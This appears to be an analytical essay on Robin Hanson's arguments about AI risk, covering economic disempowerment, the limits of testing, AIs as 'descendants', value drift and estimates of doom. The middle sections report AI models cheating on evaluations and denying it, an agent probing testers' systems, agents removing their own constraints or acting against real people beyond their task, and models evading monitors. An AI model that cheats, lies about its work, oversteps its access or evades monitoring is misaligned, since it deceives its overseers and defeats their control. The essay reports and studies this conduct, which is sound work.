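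Hanson's framing of the problem has since gained some support. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists' tools are the best way to study AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. But a researcher can use those tools without agreeing with Hanson that losses will be modest. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, Phelps and Ranson reported that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task.

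### Growing rich and losing influence

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano about his scenario, he told them he expected ordinary rents. He was more worried about what AIs would eventually do with them. Suppose humans start out owning everything, AIs take 20% of the returns on human wealth, and both reinvest all they get. After n doublings of the economy, the human share is

2^(−0.2n).

In another illustrative case, total wealth doubles every four months for five years, or 15 times. If humans then owned only an eighth of it, they would still be about 4,000 times as rich as before. In Quillette, Hanson discusses a similar future in which humans live comfortably but no longer run civilisation. He notes that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position fairly.

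*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that such a process could end in catastrophe without any sudden takeover. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work and make decisions. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose influence over the economy, and whoever holds economic power also shapes culture and politics. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others until people can no longer reverse them.

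There are several objections to this. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would let power slip away if their AIs obeyed them. It suggests they would more likely gain power while most people lost it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects resistance and conflict, and complains that these scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process.

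Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But resistance works best while governments still need workers and soldiers, and a world run by a few dozen people would be a poor outcome for everyone else. Losing influence over governments also weakens Hanson's assumption that property rights will hold, because governments enforce those rights and people without influence can't count on them to continue.

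### Would ordinary testing notice?

Hanson relies on testing to catch an AI whose goals have gone wrong, and he describes most computer systems as "very well tested".

A commenter under Shapira's reply who had written a lot of software disagreed, saying that companies don't test rigorously outside a few fields such as chip design, medicine and aerospace, and that failures are constant even there. One reply was that nearly every business tracks its revenue in detail and would quickly investigate if customers started leaving. The commenter answered that companies fix the bugs whose cost they can measure, and that a hostile superintelligence would barely reduce revenue before it had won. Another commenter cited Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that much of the internet relied on, which went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, which lasted about seven years by that commenter's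 count.

The internet survived both flaws, which gives some support to Hanson's view that people can live with imperfect control. But neither flaw could deliberately hide itself, as an AI might. Hanson told a reader on Overcoming Bias that the important thing is to test an AI's behaviour in the contexts you care about and adjust when it deviates a lot. Another reader pointed out that Hanson must then think AIs are unlikely to behave well only during tests, or that testers would easily catch any that did.

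Since then, testers have been able to observe real agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. In another case, the testers had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the testers' systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI says it did no damage.

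OpenAI has published cases of its own agents going rogue. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". By mid-October the company had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Engineers eventually noticed these problems, roughly as Hanson predicted, but a delay of months is a long time if AI progress is speeding up.

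Monitoring is also getting harder. Engineers often check on an agent by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were following instructions, so this is evidence of ability, not of a wish to escape. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

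In 2023 Hanson could fairly write that chatbots were nothing like the AIs people feared, broadly capable agents that improved themselves and hid their intentions. That is much less true now. The leading models are broadly capable, and companies use them as agents on long tasks. They help with AI research but can't yet do it well alone. They sometimes conceal or deny particular misdeeds, but that is well short of keeping up a secret plan against their owners.

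### The case for waiting

Even if control turns out to be hard, Hanson thought 2023 was too early to do much about it, just as people in 1500 could have done little to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he had similarly imagined people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war. He said useful safety work usually needs a concrete design. Engineers can work out what happens if a certain pipe bursts in a certain nuclear plant, but not in an abstract description of one. Resources saved now would also be available later, when people know more. He thought a hundred people, or even ten, might be enough to think about future problems in the meantime, and he worried that too many early warnings would lead the public to ignore a real one.

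These are good reasons to wait if AI is centuries away, and in 2019 Hanson thought it was at least one century away and perhaps several. He also said that people should start building a field when the time left is roughly the time needed to build it, so his advice to wait depended on his forecast being right. GPT-2 already existed when he gave the interview, and today's agents descend from models like it, so researchers had something much closer to a concrete design than anyone had in 1500. Shapira agreed that present ignorance about control resembles the ignorance of 1500, but thought nothing else about the situation had a parallel in that period.

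Hanson also recalls that people have grown anxious about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led many to fear, wrongly, that machines would soon take over all human work. Shapira doesn't count this as evidence, because he expects the danger to begin only when AI gets close to human ability. Repeated false alarms are a reason to doubt the next one, but a weaker reason once machines can do many of the things people had feared.

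Hanson's case against slowing AI is separate from his case for waiting. He accuses people worried about AI of making a Pascal's wager, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Shapira replied that the chance is not tiny, and recalled that over a third of people working in AI put the near-term existential risk at 5% or more. The surveys found even more concern than that. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", on the scale of human extinction, and 48% gave at least a 10% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. But the main questions set no date, so "near-term" was Shapira's addition. Hanson distrusts surveys like these because researchers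 give very different timescales when the wording changes.

A 5% risk is not a Pascal's wager, but Hanson's point doesn't depend on the label. He thinks worriers assume that a slower world would reach the same total progress later, whereas he fears that regulation could stop progress altogether. Suppose that slowing AI cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but has a 4% chance of halting progress for good, which would forfeit half the value of the future. The expected loss is two points, so slowing is a mistake. If the chance of a permanent halt is 1%, the loss is half a point and slowing is worth it. (These figures too are illustrative.)

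Hanson's main evidence for a high chance that a slowdown in AI would become permanent is nuclear power. He thinks regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios has prevented most of that technology's potential for seventy years. A reader on Overcoming Bias blamed the cost of building large plants safely, and another answered that excessive regulation causes that cost. Even if Hanson is right about reactors, the world kept growing on other sources of energy, and a country can still decide to build them, so this example isn't enough to show that an AI slowdown would be permanent. So far, AI progress has sped up even as public worry has grown. Hanson's other concern, perhaps a stronger one, is that enforcing a slowdown might require a great deal of centralised control, which would bring its own dangers.

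Hanson ends the post by saying he prefers to carry on and work harder on controls "when we better see concrete serious control problems to ...". Current problems meet that standard. They are concrete because they involve particular agents that people can study, and they are serious enough for OpenAI to call some of them critical, though none has come close to a catastrophe. Hanson could accept this and still oppose slowing AI, but he could no longer say it is too early to put much effort into control.

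AISI's experience in 2026 shows that dealing with problems as they appear can work. In August it reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. It could make these fixes because it had seen what the agents did. If models become harder to monitor, more problems will go unseen for months, as OpenAI's two critical cases did.

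## Are future AIs our descendants, and does it matter if their values differ from ours?

"AI Risk, Again" treats the strangeness of AIs as a problem of control. Hanson writes that humans would be culturally distant from the AIs in charge and would probably lose more to them in rents. The post doesn't explain why anyone should accept a future run by AIs whose values differ from ours, but in other essays Hanson argues that future AIs are our descendants and that we should be as indulgent towards them as people usually are towards their children.

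The idea that AIs are our descendants is older than Hanson's essays. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, recalls that in 1987 the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines that would make us proud "when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Hanson takes the phrase "mind children" from Moravec and another AI pioneer, Marvin Minsky. A related hope circulates among people who build AI. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a host telling AI workers at a Silicon Valley dinner that theirs was the last generation that would need to procreate biologically. He expected people to upload their minds instead, which is closer to Hanson's ems than to AI.

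### Rivals and children

Hanson set out the argument in August 2023 in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He gave a shorter version in June 2024 in Reason magazine, as part of *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others. It has four steps:

1. Evolution makes creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them, and warier the more those rivals differ from them. It makes creatures indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones.
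2. A descendant is anything that inherits behaviour-shaping information from you, whether or not it has your DNA.
3. Future AIs will inherit a great deal from us. They don't exist yet, so they can't be our rivals.
4. People who fear them for being strange are therefore turning an instinct meant for rivals against their own offspring.

Hanson compares creating AIs to settling space. He thinks it would be a mistake to ban people from leaving Earth because settlers would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might kill them. Once both groups exist, it may make sense to take sides, but today the future inhabitants of Earth and of space are all our descendants. In his view, AIs are also our descendants, who spread into the space of possible minds.

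Hanson's one exception is that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, this exception covers almost everyone. A family on Earth could have grandchildren who live on Mars but not grandchildren who are AIs, so every family line would lose if AIs displaced biological humans.

One of Hanson's readers made a similar point by asking how people would feel if everyone on Earth were going to descend from a single family of a different ethnicity and culture. The reader thought AIs would be somebody's descendants, but not most people's. Hanson could answer that AIs learn from text written by millions of people, so they inherit from far more of humanity than the few companies that own them. That seems right about knowledge and ways of speaking, but less convincing about goals, because a company can shape those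 in later training.

The point about timing in the third step also gives Hanson's conclusion too little support. He accepts that people on Earth might reasonably treat space settlers as rivals once such settlers exist. If we can foresee a similar conflict with AIs, we should prepare before the AIs become powerful.

Another reader mentioned that evolution also gave us instincts to protect us from predators and parasites. Some parasites survive by exploiting parental care, as a cuckoo chick does when it gets a smaller bird to feed it. So we would need to know what an AI will do before deciding that we should indulge it.

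### Descendants without DNA

Many people told Hanson that calling AIs descendants was only a metaphor. He replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, that he means it literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, things that tend to cause similar future things with the same tendency will spread wherever they can, and those future things are their descendants. DNA is one special case, and Hanson thinks cultural evolution has mattered more than DNA for humans for many hundreds of thousands of years.

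Hanson accepts that this definition has odd results. If you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants. They aren't valuable ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop. A computer virus is a better descendant, particularly if it can change the copies it makes. So is a novel that leads other authors to write similar novels. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, need our support the most, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria.

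The condition about harm deserves more attention than Hanson gives it. An AI that killed everyone would fail it, whatever it had inherited. We can't know whether a particular AI deserves indulgence until we settle how likely it is to hurt people, which is what Hanson and his opponents were already arguing about.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, argues that Hanson's definition of descendants confuses genes with memes, the units of culture that people copy from one another. Humans carry many separate lines of inheritance, and something can descend from one without descending from the others. AIs would inherit our memes but not our DNA. If they replaced us, our DNA would die out, so resisting them would be competition between lineages, not an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that Hanson's definition counts even the bacteria we excrete as descendants.

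Biologists have a formula, Hamilton's rule, that helps here. A gene for helping others tends to spread when

r × B > C.

B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper, and r measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the same gene as the helper than a random member of the population is. Since r is one half for a child but zero for an AI, natural selection acting on DNA does not favor helping an AI, however much the AI gains.

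Hanson would say that culture follows the same logic and that AIs can carry plenty of culture. One of his readers tested this with a puzzle about animals that adopt random infants of their species. They would have many "descendants", but a gene for adopting wouldn't spread, because the infants are no more likely than others to carry it. The habit could still spread if the infants learned it from the adults, which is the case that interests Hanson. But then the habit benefits, rather than the animals that adopt. Similarly, our laws and jokes might flourish among AIs even if no humans were left.

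Hanson can defend calling future AIs our descendants, but the word doesn't make people feel toward AIs what they usually feel toward descendants. Another reader asked whether we would think of super-intelligent llamas as our descendants if we engineered and looked after them. By Hanson's definition we probably should, to the extent that they learned from us, but most people who want grandchildren would not accept the llamas as a substitute.

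### How different would their values be?

Hanson already held much of this view in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, when he wrote a short response to a chapter on AI risk by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A later forum post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, reprints the response in full. In a passage where they worried about AI, Hanson replaced "AI" with "descendant". The passage then read like an old complaint that the young have more power than their elders and care about different things.

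Hanson argued that such conflicts get worse as change speeds up. Human values have changed throughout history, and they changed faster when human capacities grew faster. Lifespans haven't shortened to match, so each generation sees more change.

The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so someone who lives to 80 sees about five doublings. If it doubled every four months, the same person would see 240. If values kept shifting as much with each doubling as they do now, one lifetime would bring as much change as roughly 3,600 years at today's pace. In his other Quillette essay, from April 2023, Hanson similarly mentions the fear that people might live through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years.

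Hanson thinks human values would drift even without AI. If people in the distant future will have values we dislike anyway, the prospect of AIs with such values is nothing new. He also expects AIs to be less alien than his opponents fear, because companies will design them to think and act roughly like humans to fit jobs and social roles made for humans.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined both claims in January 2024. He thought Hanson hadn't argued enough for the claim about AIs. In his view, Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that companies train to fit into the human economy to AIs that share human values, and takes for granted that laws against killing people or seizing their property will still bind AIs once they hold most of the hard power. Carlsmith took the claim about future humans more seriously, though he suspected that Hanson exaggerates how much the ancient Greeks would dislike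 modern values if they had time to reflect on them.

Others thought Hanson had compared changes of very different sizes. A commenter under the reprinted response wrote that generations have disagreed about which god to worship or whether to kill their enemies, but not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Generations also rarely have both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents. Another commenter thought Hanson's criticism worked well for ems, which would start out with human values, but not for AIs, whose makers have to give them those values.

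Hanson came close to a concession on this question in a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers from about the same time. He wrote that new generations might, in the extreme, exterminate old ones, and he attributed our survival partly to the empathy for infants and elderly relatives that humans evolved through natural selection. An AI would need another source for that empathy.

Language models have made Hanson's talk of inheritance more plausible than it was in 2012. Muehlhauser and Salamon hoped for AIs with transparent designs and clearly defined goals. Companies have instead trained models on a large share of what people have written, so the models have learned our jokes, laws and love stories. But a model can know about a value without holding it, as a con artist may know a great deal about honesty. The cheating and denials that AISI found are familiar human failings, so they are weak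 evidence about whether the models' deeper goals are alien.

In another post, *The demographic transition revisited*, On Memetics also disputes Hanson's use of the word "drift", which in biology means change without selection. Hanson claims that falling birth rates are the clearest sign of harmful cultural drift. The post replies that memes are competing with genes for people's time and resources, and winning. The distinction also matters for AI. If AI values merely drifted, they might stay close to where they started for a long time. Selection would instead move them towards whatever got AIs copied most, which might be helpfulness to customers or a talent for acquiring resources.

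### How much difference should we accept?

People who agree about how far values will move could still disagree about whether to mind. Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is "othering", meaning marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it is different. In the April 2023 essay he blames prejudice against metal minds and a fear of change that grows when people lack knowledge. He points out that in recent centuries people have usually done better by trading with their enemies than by trying to control or isolate them.

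Hanson also makes an economic argument against enslaving AIs. Because AIs are easy to copy, competition would push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. An owner would therefore lose little by freeing an AI, whereas an enslaved AI that resented its position might revolt.

Carlsmith grants that the worry about othering has some merit, but he doesn't think it describes people like Yudkowsky very well. They don't mind that AIs are made of silicon, and they are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds. It is reasonable to fear someone who is different if the difference is that he wants to kill your children. One commenter defended the part of Hanson's charge about lumping all AIs together. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group with shared interests. AIs might be just as divided.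 This is a reason to doubt scenarios in which all AIs act together, but a weak one if the AIs are copies of the same model.

In his 2012 response, Hanson called people who want to prevent unwanted changes in values "value totalitarians". He compared them to rulers who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. He was wary of the concentrated power they would need, but still thought their approach deserved consideration. A commenter replied that somebody has to choose, and that if one design would produce a friendly AI and another an unfriendly one, choosing the friendly design is no more brainwashing than choosing the other. Carlsmith agrees about minds that don't exist yet, but he notes that current training alters an existing system, which makes the comparison with brainwashing harder to dismiss.

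Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process produced their own values, and that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be too. He would rather ask whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be pleased with how we turned out. If we could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then by his own standards he would have been mistaken to prevent its abolition. But Hanson doesn't think reasoning caused most of the change in values, so he can't take comfort in this argument. If our successors' values would horrify us even once we fully understood them, Carlsmith sees a case for more control over the future. He is uneasy about where that leads, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

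Carlsmith's objection seems right. Value drift among humans shows that we could lose what we care about even without AI. That doesn't make the loss acceptable, just as the certainty of dying eventually is no reason to accept being killed this year.

Hanson doesn't welcome every change in values. In Faggella's interview *Robin Hanson*, he warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. If we judge successors by their ability to survive and spread, AIs may well qualify, but someone who cares mostly about happiness or justice would want to judge them differently.

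Hanson's own proposal for protecting old values is modest. In his reply to Chalmers, he suggests strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to maintain particular loyalties. Compound interest would give them a lot to pay with, since $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about $131,500 in a century. Courts now enforce few such terms, because people dislike the dead controlling the living. For the plan to work among AIs, they would also need a reason to obey the courts.

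Some people object to machine successors even if their values are good. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, revisits the bioethicist Nick Agar's case against radically enhanced humans, which Hughes spent fifteen years opposing. Agar argued that our values are anchored in what we are, and that a benevolent power we can't understand would still rule over us. Hughes still supports gradual, democratic enhancement of humans, but he now thinks Agar's argument is strong against alien machine minds. On this view, we have no obligation to create beings who will replace or govern us, even if we call them our children.

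### What counts as doom?

These disagreements affect the probabilities people quote. Shapira reported Hanson's probability of doom as under 1%. The introduction to *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* gives the same figure for something narrower, a fast takeoff that ends the world. Hanania also writes there that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually and that its rulers will probably not be much like us, which many people would also call doom.

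A commenter on 1a3orn's review of the old debate called the low figure a misconception, at least if doom means human extinction. The commenter recalled Hanson giving about a 30% chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI, but didn't have a link. In an older discussion, one person recalled an estimate of about 1% for foom destroying the world, and another said Hanson's figure for AI risk of all kinds, including ems, was somewhere between 1% and 50%. All these figures are unconfirmed secondhand reports of Hanson's views.

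They could still all be roughly accurate, since they describe different events. A year is also a long time in Hanson's picture of the future. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow as much in that year as it would in 180 years at the present pace. Extinction within the year would therefore not require one AI to take over in a weekend.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single AI suddenly kills everyone, and a 30% chance that humans die out more slowly while AIs carry on a civilisation that inherited much from ours. Two people could accept both estimates and still disagree about the probability of doom. One who counts any human extinction as doom would say 31%, while one who regards the AIs as worthy heirs might say 1%.

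One reader asked Hanson whether he thinks the risks are tiny or doesn't regard being replaced as a risk. His essays suggest some of both. He thinks it would be a disaster if AIs violently seized human property and left most people dead, but he considers this unlikely. He worries much less about AIs that outcompete humans within the law.

Estimates of AI risk would be more useful if people named the event and the period they cover. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, did both in September 2026, when he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The 30% attributed to Hanson also concerns extinction, so the two figures can be compared, but the 30% covers a year that would begin only when AI reaches human level.
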